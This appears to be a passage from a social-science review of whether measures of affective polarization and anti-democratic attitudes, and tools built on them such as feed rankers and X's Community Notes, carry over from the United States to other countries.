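They also found that, when asked directly, members of China's ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi, but in the lists Han support was about 20 points higher. An error that affected both groups equally couldn't have reversed their order. If the lists are accurate, fear distorts direct answers more in the group that faces more repression, and it may do so on every political question at once, a kind of bias that invariance tests can't detect.

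List experiments only partly solve the problem for affective polarization. They estimate the share of a group that holds an attitude, so they cannot give each person a score, and their estimates are imprecise. The estimate of 81 percent support for Putin had a 95 percent confidence interval of 70 to 91. The Russian and Chinese experiments measured support for leaders and governments, so a researcher studying hostility toward people would need new items, such as "I would be unhappy if my child married a supporter of the president", each with its own placebo. *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism* (Baik and Shen, 2025) proposes looking instead for groups of respondents whose patterns of answers suggest falsification.

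### Parties that few people identify with

Chile holds free elections, but the share of Chileans who identify with a party fell from around 70 percent in the early 1990s to only about a quarter in 2022. Many also don't place themselves on the left or the right. Judged by party loyalty, Chileans had little basis for affective polarization.

In September 2022, Chileans voted on a draft constitution, and 62 percent rejected it. *Does affective polarization make citizens more extreme* finds that the plebiscite created identities based on opinion, with high affective polarization between the two sides. Two weeks before the vote, people who had made up their minds rated "approve" and "reject" voters about as far apart as American partisans rate Democrats and Republicans. The gap between their ratings of people on the left and people on the right was much smaller, about 30 points out of 100. A researcher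 who asked only about left and right would have concluded that Chile was mildly polarized.

The people that labels like these refer to can change quickly. In December 2023, Chileans voted on a second draft constitution, written by a right-dominated council, and the left campaigned against it. "Reject voters" now meant largely different people. A ranking system trained in 2022 to identify the two camps would have misclassified many posts fifteen months later, and a survey that repeated the same question would have compared feelings about two different groups.

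### When a party stands for a people

Kenya has parties and competitive elections, but its politicians have often built coalitions from ethnic groups. Leading Kikuyu and Kalenjin politicians were on opposite sides in the 2007 election, and more than 1,000 people died in the violence that followed. In 2013, Uhuru Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, and William Ruto, a Kalenjin, ran together and won. A Kikuyu voter who rated Ruto's party at 10 degrees on a feeling thermometer in 2007 might have disliked the party, feared the Kalenjin, or both.

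Researchers could separate partisan from ethnic hostility by asking about people whose ethnicity and vote don't match. Suppose a voter rates a rival party's supporters at 10 degrees. If she rates members of those supporters' ethnic group who vote for another party at 60, she mainly dislikes the party. If she rates them at 15, the party label adds little to her dislike of them. The 2013 alliance offered another test, since ethnic hostility, unlike purely partisan hostility, should outlast a change of coalition.

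Ethnic divisions don't necessarily produce hostility. Falkenberg and colleagues report that several comparative studies found no inherent link between social divisions and damaging forms of polarization, although political leaders can exploit those divisions. An experiment in Bosnia-Herzegovina, in which leaving Facebook increased polarization, suggests that the distinction between party and people may still matter for a social media feed.

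Language models can also confuse a party's position with the community behind it. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026), nine models placed parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10. One scale concerns whether a party wants to keep or abolish power-sharing between religious groups, as in Lebanon and Iraq. The models' scores for Hezbollah and the Amal Movement, both rooted in Lebanon's Shia community, spanned 13 to 14 points. Some models seem to have scored the parties' stated opposition to sectarian quotas, and others their sectarian character. A similar ambiguity arises when a model rates posts that attack Hezbollah, because the target might be an armed movement or the Shia.

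### A blank is not a zero

Gara's data set leaves a party's score blank when a question doesn't apply to it. Pan-Arabism, the idea that Arab countries belong together politically, is not a meaningful question for a Jewish-Israeli party, so the party gets no score on that scale. A zero would mean that the party stood halfway between the two positions.

Scoring a party as zero when a scale does not apply to it distorts the average. Suppose a region has ten parties, and the scale for sectarian power-sharing applies to only two of them, which score −8 and −6. Their average is −7. If a researcher enters zeros for the other eight, the average becomes −1.4, and the region looks almost neutral on power-sharing.

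Affective polarization needs the same rule. The voter in the earlier example who dislikes all four parties equally has a real score of zero on Wagner's spread, because he compared the parties and found no difference. A citizen of a state without rival parties has no score, and entering zero for everyone there would make that state appear to be the least polarized country in the world.

A question can also apply but be ambiguous. On the scale for support of or opposition to "the regime", five of the nine models placed Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist movement that overthrew Syria's government, at −10 or −9. The other four placed it between +7 and +8. The models agreed on the facts, but some interpreted "the regime" as the government the movement overthrew and others as the one it now runs. Averaging the scores would give about −2, a moderate position that no model chose. Three language-model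 coders examined the 22 most divided cases on this scale and attributed 64 percent of the disagreement to differences in interpretation, mostly of this kind.

This is a useful demonstration but not yet a validated measure of Middle Eastern politics. The nine models' ratings agree closely overall, but their training texts overlap, so the models may share errors. The only human ratings so far are Gara's own.

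The feed rankers have no way to mark a variable as not applicable. Under Jia and colleagues' codebook, a post from a country without elections would get the lowest score for support for undemocratic candidates, just like an American post that didn't mention any. Piccardi and colleagues' system would record a "no". If three of its eight variables made no sense in a country, a post would need four yeses out of five, instead of four out of eight, before the system moved it down. The system would demote fewer posts there, and its records would make the country look healthier than it was. A developer could lower the threshold, but the score would still measure a narrower construct.

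### Is only the label different?

A psychologist might reply that these are all cases of people favouring their own group and disliking outsiders, and that whether the outsiders are Republicans, the Muslim Brotherhood or voters who reject a constitution depends on history. On this view, researchers can keep the construct and change the name of the group in the question.

Evidence supports the idea that affective polarization can develop around divisions other than party. The theory behind it came from experiments with groups formed on trivial grounds, not from research on parties. Nugent recruited ordinary Tunisians instead of politicians partly because she thinks the process can occur in anyone. In Chile, strong hostility formed around a choice that had not existed a few years earlier.

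A political division does not reliably make the people on either side hostile to each other. Siiutkin, in *How Do Ordinary Citizens Experience Polarization Under an Authoritarian Regime*, analysed 213 interviews with Russians who supported, opposed or were undecided about the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Conflicts flared at first and then faded. People found that their opponents were mostly relatives, friends and colleagues, and they avoided the subject to protect those relationships. They also shared many other views, including a dislike of corruption. Some may have kept quiet out of fear, and interviews can't easily distinguish hostility that has faded from hostility that people have stopped expressing. Still, these Russians did not end up in two hostile camps, even though a war is a far larger disagreement than most party disputes.

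The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that the capacity for hostility is general but local conditions determine its target and strength. To support the stronger claim, researchers could first identify the political group that people in each country most dislike, then ask the same questions about that group and test whether the loadings and intercepts match across countries. They would also need to show that the answers predict the same behaviour, such as avoiding or discriminating against members of the group, and that a treatment that reduces hostility toward a party also reduces it toward a sect or a regime's supporters. If the treatment worked on one and not the other, changing the group's name in the questions would not be enough to adapt the construct to another country.

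Even if all these tests succeeded, a developer would still need someone with local knowledge to supply the label, because the obvious label can be wrong, as it would have been in Egypt before 2011.

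## Do questions about democracy identify anti-democratic attitudes everywhere?

In Belarus, China, Egypt, Russia and Qatar, at least 70 percent of survey respondents say they support democracy. *The Legitimacy Puzzle* (Kruse, Ravlik and Welzel, 2017) lists other autocracies with similar figures, and earlier research put support at 80 to 90 percent in Zimbabwe, Azerbaijan and Morocco. Taken at face value, these answers mean that anti-democratic attitudes are rare in some of the world's least democratic countries. *Democracy Misunderstood* (Welzel and Kirsch, 2017) cites a finding that, across 80 nations, public support for democracy explains less than 30 percent of the variation in levels of democracy.

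Some respondents may praise democracy because they are afraid to give any other answer. Others may just be polite about a word that nearly everyone approves of, which happens in democracies too. Democracy Fund's *Democracy Hypocrisy* reports that more than 80 percent of Americans call democracy a fairly or very good system, but fewer than half supported democratic norms consistently across several surveys over seven years. People may also praise democracy sincerely but mean something else by it.

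### Testing questions about support

Gal Ariely and Eldad Davidov tested the World Values Survey's questions about democracy for invariance in *Can we Rate Public Support for Democracy in a Comparable Way?* (2011). Sokolov's *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* (2021) lists their work among several studies in which the survey's attitude measures were often not comparable across countries.

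If the word "democracy" causes the trouble, researchers can leave it out. In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Support for Democracy*, Claassen, Ackermann and colleagues (2024) put together 17 concrete statements about the institutions of liberal democracy, such as "The government should be able to censor media sources that are too critical". Some of the statements came from earlier surveys. The researchers collected answers in 19 countries in 2022 and 2023, mostly online, and tested whether a single attitude, support for liberal democracy, could account for the pattern of answers in each country.

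It did so adequately in only six: Norway, the United States, Portugal, Greece, the Netherlands and Taiwan. The fit was generally better in richer countries. Claassen and colleagues conclude that the full set doesn't reach even configural invariance, the weakest level. Concrete wording therefore didn't make the scale comparable, but it showed which statements caused the problem.

In Chile and Peru, which had recently had violent protests, people who supported the other democratic institutions tended to be less willing to protect protests that inconvenience others. In Spain, supporters of liberal democracy were less likely to want courts to overrule the government, perhaps because the conflict over Catalan independence had drawn the courts into politics. In Hungary, where Fidesz had kept winning elections while weakening democratic institutions, supporters were more likely to doubt that everyone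 should be able to vote, given how little many voters know and how easily they can be misled. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results.

Other statements worked as expected in every country. People who supported liberal democracy also tended to support free criticism of the government and equality before the law, and to oppose bending electoral rules. Of the two statements about courts, the one on whether courts should be able to overrule the government was a poor indicator of support for liberal democracy in some countries, but the one on whether the government should be able to ignore rulings "regarded as politically biased" was a good indicator everywhere. Claassen and colleagues selected seven of the 17 statements for a shorter, more internally consistent scale.

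### What people count as democratic

Researchers can also ask people what they think democracy is. The World Values Survey's sixth wave, from 2010 to 2014, asked respondents to rate possible features of democracy from 1 (not essential) to 10 (essential). Welzel and Kirsch compare three liberal features with three they call authoritarian notions of democracy.

| Feature | Rated 8 or higher | Rated 1 |
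|---|---|---|
| People choose their leaders in free elections | 67% | 3% |
| Women have the same rights as men | 65% | 4% |
| Civil rights protect people from state oppression | 56% | 4% |
| People obey their rulers | 37% | 12% |
| The army takes over when government is incompetent | 21% | 28% |
| Religious authorities ultimately interpret the laws | 18% | 28% |

Many people accept features from both groups. More than 15,000 of the roughly 75,000 respondents scored above 0.6 on both sets, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Most of them lived in sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East, South Asia and the former Soviet Union. Welzel and Kirsch argue that rejecting the authoritarian notions is a better sign of democratic attitudes than accepting the liberal ones, because almost everybody accepts the liberal ones. They also argue that the answers are sincere and that people who hold the authoritarian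 notions can support "democracy" and an authoritarian government at the same time.

The three authoritarian questions do not form a comparable scale by the usual standard. Sokolov found that they fail at the configural level, with loadings that differ between countries in size and sign. "People obey their rulers" was the most ambiguous of the three. He notes that no democracy could survive if its citizens refused to obey the government's decrees, so a respondent who rates obedience highly may be thinking only of ordinary duties such as paying taxes. Sokolov still considers the three questions usable as a formative index, which is also how Welzel defended his emancipative values index.

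The liberal questions did better. They failed the test for scalar invariance, so Sokolov tried the alignment method, which looks for the solution with the fewest large differences between countries. Depending on the question, between 37 and 55 percent of countries still had a deviating intercept, far above the usual guideline of 20 percent. A simulation nevertheless recovered the national averages with correlations above .98, and Sokolov concludes that the averages are approximately comparable. But the simulation assumed that the model's estimates were true, so it can't rule out a bias that affects all three questions.

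Kruse and colleagues measured how much people overrate or underrate democracy in their own country. About 93,000 people in 75 countries had rated how democratically their country is governed, and the researchers subtracted an index of how democratic the country actually is from each rating. If a German and a Russian both answer 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the index gives Germany 0.9 and Russia 0.2, the German underrates Germany's democracy by 0.3 and the Russian overrates Russia's by 0.4. The average difference was +0.55 in Vietnam and about +0.40 in China and Rwanda, compared with −0.45 in Slovenia and the United Kingdom.

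This calculation produces overrating in autocracies and underrating in democracies whenever people's grades vary less between countries than actual levels of democracy do. Even random answers would have that effect. Kruse and colleagues reject the idea that people guess, because the average accuracy was 0.66 and they expected guessing to give 0.1. But their accuracy score measures how close an answer is rather than whether it is exactly right, so someone picking numbers at random in a country with a true score of 0.2 would average about 0.64. National averages do rise somewhat with actual democracy (a correlation of .42), which is better evidence against pure guessing. People's views of how fair their elections were had only a weak correlation with their grades (.20), which suggests that some noticed manipulation and called the country democratic anyway.

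### Choosing between two countries

A different method gives a more reassuring answer. In *People Consistently View Elections and Civil Liberties as Key Components of Democracy* (*Science*, 2024), Chu, Williamson and Yeung asked 6,150 people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States to compare pairs of invented countries and choose the more democratic one. The researchers randomly varied nine features of each country. Because the other features balance out, the effect of elections is how much more often people chose countries with free and fair elections than countries with none.

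That difference was 17 percentage points overall and between 13 and 20 points in each of the six countries. Strong protection of civil liberties had an effect of 16 points, equal rights for men and women 14, and economic equality 10. Limits on the leader's power mattered less than elections or liberties. Whether citizens obeyed or challenged the government made little difference, even in Egypt and Thailand. Chu and colleagues therefore found little sign that authoritarian governments had redefined the word "democracy".

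Ratings show what people accept as democratic and choices show what they put first, so the two can differ and both be right. Suppose Asha and Ben both rate free elections at 9 as a feature of democracy, but Asha rates obedience to rulers at 8 and Ben rates it at 2. From these ratings, only Asha appears to hold an authoritarian notion of democracy. Yet if they compare a country that has free elections and disobedient citizens with one that has obedient citizens and no elections, both may choose the first.

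This doesn't explain everything. If people like Asha were common, obedience should have made a clear difference in the experiment when countries were otherwise alike, and it didn't. Some of the high ratings may come from a habit of agreeing, which a forced choice doesn't allow. That habit would raise ratings of contradictory features together, and liberal and authoritarian ratings were in fact positively correlated in India (.45), though negatively correlated in Japan (−.41). The experiment also left out army takeovers and religious authority, the two most starkly authoritarian ideas. Because its results are averages, a population split evenly between people who admire obedience and people who admire protest would appear indifferent.

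The ratings support part of Chu and colleagues' conclusion. Sokolov points out that the average authoritarian score was no higher than the average liberal score in any country surveyed, although the published version of Welzel and Kirsch's *Democracy Misunderstood* (2018) states that authoritarian notions mix with and "even overshadow" liberal ones in many places.

People who agree on the principle can still disagree about cases. The invented countries were described with labels such as "freely and fairly contested", so respondents didn't have to decide whether a particular election deserved the label. Chu and colleagues identify this as a question for future research. They also caution that their sample included no South American country and no tightly controlled state such as China or Vietnam.

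### What voters will trade for democracy

People who value democracy may still vote for someone who damages it. Graham and Svolik (2020) studied this in *Democracy in America?* with a candidate-choice experiment, in which respondents choose between invented candidates with different parties, policies and personal backgrounds. Some candidates also held an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that support the other party. Respondents did not have to say what they thought of democracy, because the researchers inferred how much they valued it from the votes candidates lost by holding such a position.

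Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7 percent of the vote on average, but only about 3.5 percent in contests where the candidates' parties and policies differed as they usually do in real elections. Voters find it harder to punish their own candidate when the only alternative is the other party. In *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), a Yale news release, Svolik says that conventional questions don't capture people's willingness to act on democratic values "when doing so is politically costly".

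Svolik had found a similar pattern in Venezuela in 2016, where voters with strong left-wing or right-wing views were more forgiving of undemocratic candidates than centrists. He and his co-authors later ran candidate-choice experiments in seven European countries and found that supporters of the illiberal right were the most tolerant of such candidates. Voters in many countries penalize undemocratic behaviour, but the size of the penalty depends on the alternatives. A voter with several parties to choose from can often leave an undemocratic candidate for a similar party, while an American would have to switch to the opposing party. If voters in both countries imposed the same penalty, that would therefore suggest a weaker commitment to democracy in the multiparty country.

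Where elections offer no real choice, researchers can ask people to choose between countries instead of candidates. Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025), in *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, asked people in six countries, including Egypt and India, which of two invented countries they would rather live in. Most preferred free elections to greater wealth, better health care or less corruption, but respondents generally chose a very safe country without democratic elections over a very dangerous one with them. They were also more willing to give up civil liberties and limits on the leader's power than to give up elections.

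These results are compatible with the weak penalties in the American experiment, because respondents don't already support a party in an invented country. Real voters may also not realize that they are giving up some democracy. Chu and colleagues cite research showing that people disagree about what threatens democracy and that partisans persuade themselves their own side is defending it.

### The eight variables outside the United States

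The AI systems that rank posts by anti-democratic attitudes use eight variables taken from a survey of American partisans. Some of these variables need only new names and examples to work in another country. With others, an answer that indicates an anti-democratic attitude in the United States can indicate support for democracy elsewhere.

| Variable | In a multiparty democracy | In an autocracy |
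|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Fits once someone has decided which parties are on a person's own side | Needs another target, such as the regime's supporters |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Fits with local examples | Can reverse, because the rules may protect the regime |
| Support for partisan violence | Fits | Fits for attacks on civilians, but armed resistance to the state is disputed |
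| Support for undemocratic candidates | Fits, but switching parties is easier | Applies only where candidates really compete |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Fits poorly | Can reverse |
| Social distrust | Can be asked, but is only loosely related to democracy | Can be asked, but caution may be sensible |
| Social distance | Fits once the out-group is known | Needs another target, and avoidance may be self-protection |
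| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Needs new facts in each country | Can reverse if the official version is false |

Support for undemocratic practices is the variable closest in name to anti-democratic attitudes, and it is also the variable whose meaning depends most on who is in power. After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, the electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing results from individual polling stations. The opposition published tally sheets that showed its own candidate far ahead. A Venezuelan who responded by writing "We will never accept this result" was defending the election, even though the same words would reject a democratic outcome if an American wrote them about the 2020 presidential election.

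The American researchers define this variable as willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain. This definition gives the right answer in both cases, but the survey question about whether one's party should reject the result of an election it loses does not. In Adcock and Collier's terms, only the indicator fails to travel. A better indicator would have to account for whether the election was fair, and a government accused of fraud is a poor source for that.

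Breaking rules to oppose a government isn't always democratic. In July 2013, the Egyptian army removed Mohamed Morsi, an elected president, after huge protests against him. Many who welcomed the army believed they were saving democracy. A developer would therefore need to judge separately whether the government can lose power through elections and whether the proposed action would leave people freer to choose the next one. Refusing to accept a fraudulent election result passes the second test, but inviting the army to rule fails it, however bad the government is.

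Opposition to bipartisanship has a different problem, because what it indicates depends on which parties would be cooperating. In the United States, wanting the two parties to work together suggests a willingness to treat opponents as legitimate. A German Christian Democrat may want her party to govern with the Social Democrats but never with the radical-right Alternative for Germany. She would seem cooperative or uncooperative depending on which party she is asked about, and she may refuse to govern with the Alternative for Germany because she thinks it would endanger democracy. More cooperation is also not always better, because if all the large parties govern together, dissatisfied voters have few alternatives except extreme parties.

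In an autocracy, cooperating with the ruling party can mean helping it look legitimate. In Hungary, opposition voters who valued liberal democracy more felt warmer toward most other opposition parties and colder toward Fidesz, which shows how cooperation and refusal can go together. Outside two-party democracies, it would be better to drop the cooperation variable than to translate it. A narrower question, such as whether lawful opponents should be allowed to compete and to govern if they win, would keep the part that concerns democracy.

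Questions about politicized facts need a correct answer. "Was Joe Biden lawfully elected?" has one, but if a developer accepted the official result for Maduro, the equivalent question would count disbelief as bias. Social distrust is usually measured by asking whether most people can be trusted, but Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Welzel found that "most people" covers a narrower circle in some countries than in others. In a country with many informers, wariness of others is also weak evidence of a person's view of democracy.

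A single post could meet several of the variables that reverse. A Venezuelan post might reject the official result, insult the ruling party's supporters, dispute the government's facts and refuse any deal with it. A model that applied the American definitions literally could answer yes on four variables, which was the threshold for moving a post down in the experiment on X.

### How many people support violence?

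Researchers disagree about how to measure support for partisan violence even in the United States, though it looks like the easiest of the eight variables to apply in other countries. Surveys had put the share of Americans who support political violence at 8 to 40 percent. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), Sean Westwood and co-authors argued that vague questions and inattentive respondents had inflated these figures.

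"Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence" reports four survey experiments with 4,904 people. Respondents read descriptions of specific attacks and said whether these were justified, rather than answering about "violence" in general, which could mean anything from a shove to a murder. The surveys also checked whether respondents had paid attention to the description. The median estimate of support for political violence was 2.9 percent, compared with 18.5 percent in earlier research. Even under generous assumptions about inattentive respondents, the estimate was no more than about 7 percent.

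Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, whose questions Westwood and co-authors had criticized, replied in a letter titled *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*. As the title suggests, they think support for violence depends on circumstances. This is a reasonable objection to relying only on reactions to particular attacks, since a person can condemn a stranger's crime and still think violence would be justified if the other side stole an election. But inattention also affects conditional questions, including the one behind the feed rankers' variable, which is about whether violence would be justified if the other party won more races.

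Inattention matters even more in comparisons between countries. Suppose 3 percent of attentive people in each of two countries support violence, and inattentive people answer yes or no at random. If 10 percent of respondents in the first country are inattentive, the survey shows 7.7 percent support. If 30 percent are inattentive in the second, it shows 17.1 percent. Support for violence then appears more than twice as high in the second country, although it is the same among attentive people in both.

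If true support for partisan violence is low, it would also be hard for a feed to reduce it further. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no effect on support for partisan violence, which could mean that the new rankings don't influence this attitude or that most participants already rejected violence.

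## Do systems that assume one line of political disagreement work worldwide?

Many people picture politics as a line from left to right. Engineers rely on a similar picture when they build systems to find agreement between opposing sides, or train chatbots to stay neutral between them. Such systems already operate in many countries.

A single line works only if people's opinions on different issues are correlated. If Americans who want lower taxes also tend to oppose abortion, one position on the line summarizes both opinions, but it can't do that where the two are unrelated.

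Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, trace the idea of a single axis of political disagreement to studies of the US Congress in the 1970s, where it predicted behaviour very well. The words "left" and "right" mean different things to voters in different countries. In the United States, people with socially liberal views tend to place themselves on the left (a correlation of .51). In Slovakia, Czechia and Bulgaria, the correlation is slightly negative, probably because voters there associate "left" with the former communist regime.

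### What divides people in 155 countries

Ibrahim and his co-authors combined surveys of 2.13 million people, all interviewed since 2013, from twelve international survey programmes and the national election studies of 17 countries. The surveys ask different questions, so the researchers used 152 questions that appear in more than one programme to link them. An item response model then placed respondents on five scales:

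- Social liberalism: acceptance of homosexuality, abortion, immigrants and ethnic minorities.
- Economic left–right: views on redistribution, progressive taxes and the government's responsibility for welfare and health care.
- Democratic commitment: authoritarian values, combined with satisfaction with how democracy is working.
- Anti-elite sentiment: perceptions of corruption and distrust of institutions.
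- Religion in government: support for religious authority over law and politics.

A public is divided on a scale if its members' positions are widely spread. The scales have arbitrary units, so the researchers compared each spread with the spread expected from that scale's usual spread and the country's general level of division. Suppose the usual spread is 0.8 on social liberalism and 0.6 on economics, and a country with an average level of division has spreads of 0.8 and 0.75. Economics is the sharper division there, because 0.75 is a quarter more than the usual 0.6, while the spread on social liberalism is no more than usual.

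| Region | Most common sharpest division | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and Central Asia | Social liberalism | 31 of 47 |
| Latin America | Economic left–right | 16 of 27 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Anti-elite sentiment | 24 of 41 |
| Middle East and North Africa | Democratic commitment | 6 of 15 |
| East Asia and the Pacific | Social liberalism, narrowly | 5 of 17 |

A Western questionnaire can miss important political divisions in a country like Iraq. Iraq ranks at only the 15th percentile of countries for division over social issues and the 61st for division over economics, but at the 88th for division over both democratic commitment and religion in government. Even five scales miss some of what divides people politically. Among Muslims in Iraq and Lebanon, being Sunni or Shia strongly predicts which party a person feels close to, but it explains less than 1 percent of the variation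 in democratic commitment.

Across 96 countries, the median correlation between people's social and economic views is 0.01. This result matters most for systems that assume a single line, because it means that in a typical country you can predict almost nothing about a person's views on abortion from their views on taxes. The United States has the highest correlation, at +0.54, followed by Canada at +0.48 and the Netherlands at +0.37. Only 24 countries exceed +0.1, and in Hungary the correlation is −0.16.

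These findings concern issue polarization, not dislike of people or parties, so they can't show which groups are hostile to each other or how strongly. They do show that developers can't assume opinions on different issues go together in other countries the way they do in the United States.

### How far to trust the comparison

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to run a formal invariance test but could not, because most of their social questions appear in only one survey programme and no question appears in all of them. They instead used a simpler screen, checking in each of five world regions whether answers to a question correlate with people's overall position on the scale. A question fails in a region if that correlation is below 0.10 or in the wrong direction.

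Some questions failed the screen in at least one region: 31 of 204 on democratic commitment, 32 of 215 on economic issues and 12 of 238 on social issues. When the researchers removed each failing question only where it failed, the sharpest division stayed the same in 143 of 154 countries. When they removed those questions everywhere, that number fell to 122. This is fairly reassuring, but the screen is lenient because a person's overall position is based partly on the answer being tested. Like a full invariance test, it also can't detect a bias that affects every question.

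The scales for democratic commitment and economic left–right worked worst, mainly in comparisons between Africa and other regions. The researchers use these two scales to rank African publics roughly against others, but not to measure how far apart they are. Democratic commitment also combines support for democracy with satisfaction with how it is working. This is awkward because someone who strongly supports democracy but lives under a rigged version of it has good reason to be dissatisfied.

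The African result in the table may simply reflect limited data. Most African countries have only two or three of the five scales, partly because Afrobarometer, the main survey programme there, asks just one suitable economic question. Anti-elite sentiment is therefore compared with few other scales. Worldwide, it is the sharpest division in 27 of the 42 countries with two or three scales, but in only 5 of the 85 countries with all five.

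More generally, different surveys of the same country give different results. In 75 countries covered by two survey programmes, the two programmes' profiles of what divides the public had an average correlation of only 0.17, compared with 0.49 for two rounds of the same programme. The sharpest division was the same in both programmes in 41 percent of cases, when chance would give 33 percent. Because most regions have their own main survey, the regional pattern partly reflects differences in the surveys' questions.

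This makes the table a poor guide to any particular country. The weak link between social and economic views is better supported. That finding comes from comparing answers each person gave in a single interview, the researchers corrected for measurement error, and an earlier study of 99 nations reached a similar conclusion.

### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections and context to posts, is the clearest case of a system used worldwide that assumes one line of political disagreement. It began in the United States in 2021 and has been available everywhere X operates since 2024 (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025, *Community Notes*). Volunteers write notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree, because a simple majority vote would let the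 larger political side win.

One ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge names its two sides, Republicans and Democrats, in its prompt. Community Notes names no sides. It estimates them from the ratings, using a model that Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, describe with this equation:

*predicted rating = baseline + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)*

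"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is in general. The rater's and the note's factors are positions on a line with zero in the middle, so their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. Because the product accounts for approval that depends on viewpoint, the note intercept measures the approval a note gets regardless of viewpoint.

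Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and there are ten equally generous raters, eight with a factor of −1 and two with a factor of +1. All ten find the first note helpful. The model can match their ratings with a note intercept of 0.5 and a note factor of 0, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The eight raters on one side find a second note helpful, and the two on the other side do not. The model can fit these ratings with an intercept of 0 and a factor of −0.5. It then predicts 0.5 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for the eight and 0.5 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for the two. X publishes notes with high intercepts, so only the first note would appear, even though 80 percent of raters found the second one helpful.

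The real model also penalizes large values, and it penalizes intercepts more heavily than factors, so when viewpoint can explain a pattern of ratings, the model tends to attribute it to viewpoint rather than helpfulness. X adds several models and rules for new regions, smaller languages and particular topics, but each model still gives a rater only one factor.

### Does the line match local politics?

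The equation does not define the line as left versus right, so the line could in principle represent any disagreement among raters. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2025; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked what it represents in 13 countries.

To measure politics independently of the ratings, they first looked at which members of parliament people on X follow, and used these patterns to find the main political divide in each country. They also used an expert survey of parties to place accounts on two scales, one from left to right and one for criticism of elites. Then they tested whether a post author's position predicted which side of the Community Notes line the post's notes fell on.

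The main political divide predicted fairly well in every country, scoring 0.81 on average on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Scores ranged from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. The main divide was generally close to the left-right divide, though in Japan and Brazil it also partly reflected attitudes toward elites.

This is good evidence that an American design can adapt to other countries. Most people probably rate notes in languages they read, so the same factor can represent somewhat different disagreements in Japan and France. A system whose prompt names two parties can't adapt in this way.

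But the evidence covers only part of the world. The 13 countries all have competitive elections and plenty of activity on Community Notes, and none is African or Arab. The researchers also defined each country's main divide by who follows which politicians, which may differ from what divides the wider public. In the 155-country study, the issue that most divided a country's parties also most divided its public in only 45 percent of cases.

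The better a line captures the main political divide, the harder it becomes to publish a note about anything the two sides disagree on. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
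| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X published 39 percent of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, which nobody defends on political grounds. These figures don't show how many of the unpublished election notes were accurate, and some of the gap may be because the election notes were worse. But Stewart and her co-authors cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74 percent of accurate notes about election misinformation did not get enough agreement.

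### A second line of disagreement

Andreou and Sirivianos asked whether one line captures all the important disagreement among raters. They refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes, giving each rater and each note two factors instead of one.

A model with more factors nearly always fits its own data better, so the researchers tested theirs on ratings they had held back. They ran the full comparison on a smaller set of 55.7 million ratings because X had replaced the original release. The second factor reduced the prediction error by 6 percent, about a quarter of the improvement from the first. A third factor reduced it by only 0.3 percent. When they shuffled the ratings at random, the second factor brought no improvement, which suggests it captures a real pattern.

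They interpret the first axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions. Notes about Covid vaccines and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out on the second axis. Notes about immigration split left from right most strongly but lie near the middle of the second axis.

To check whether the second axis only separates topics, the researchers estimated each rater's position on both axes without using the notes on Covid and Ukraine. These positions still helped predict how the same people rated the Covid and Ukraine notes, and positions on the second axis helped more than those on the first. The second axis therefore seems to reflect a viewpoint that people carry from one topic to another.

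It is less certain that the axis measures trust in institutions. Nobody asked the raters whether they trust institutions, and the second factor in this test correlated only weakly (.26) with that axis. Raters' positions on the axis also differ somewhat between the regional and language groups that X sorts them into, so part of what looks like trust could be a difference between countries.

A model with only a left–right factor can miss other kinds of disagreement. Suppose four people rate a note that cites a national health agency. One person on the left and one on the right trust the agency and find the note helpful. The other two, also one from each side, distrust the agency and reject the note. The model can do no better than predict 0.5 for all four, which is also what it would predict for a note they all found somewhat helpful. A second factor would distinguish the two notes.

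X rarely publishes notes that cause little disagreement between left and right but a lot on the second axis. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, the researchers selected the fifth that divided left and right the least. Within that group, X had published 71.5 percent of the notes with the least disagreement on the second axis and 11.7 percent of those with the most.

That drop doesn't mean X should publish the notes that split raters on the second axis. A single line discards the information that one group of raters supports them, but their intercepts are low whether the model uses one factor or two, so adding a second factor would not get them published under X's current rule. Andreou and Sirivianos caution that some of them may simply be less helpful. If X required agreement across both divides, its rule would become stricter. If agreement across either one were enough, X would publish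 more notes, possibly including some that only people who distrust institutions find helpful.

The two audits are compatible because they tested different things. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the line follows the main divide, and Andreou and Sirivianos found that it leaves out a weaker one. The Japanese and Brazilian results are also consistent with this, because a single line that summarizes two disagreements will tilt toward attitudes to elites where those attitudes matter more.

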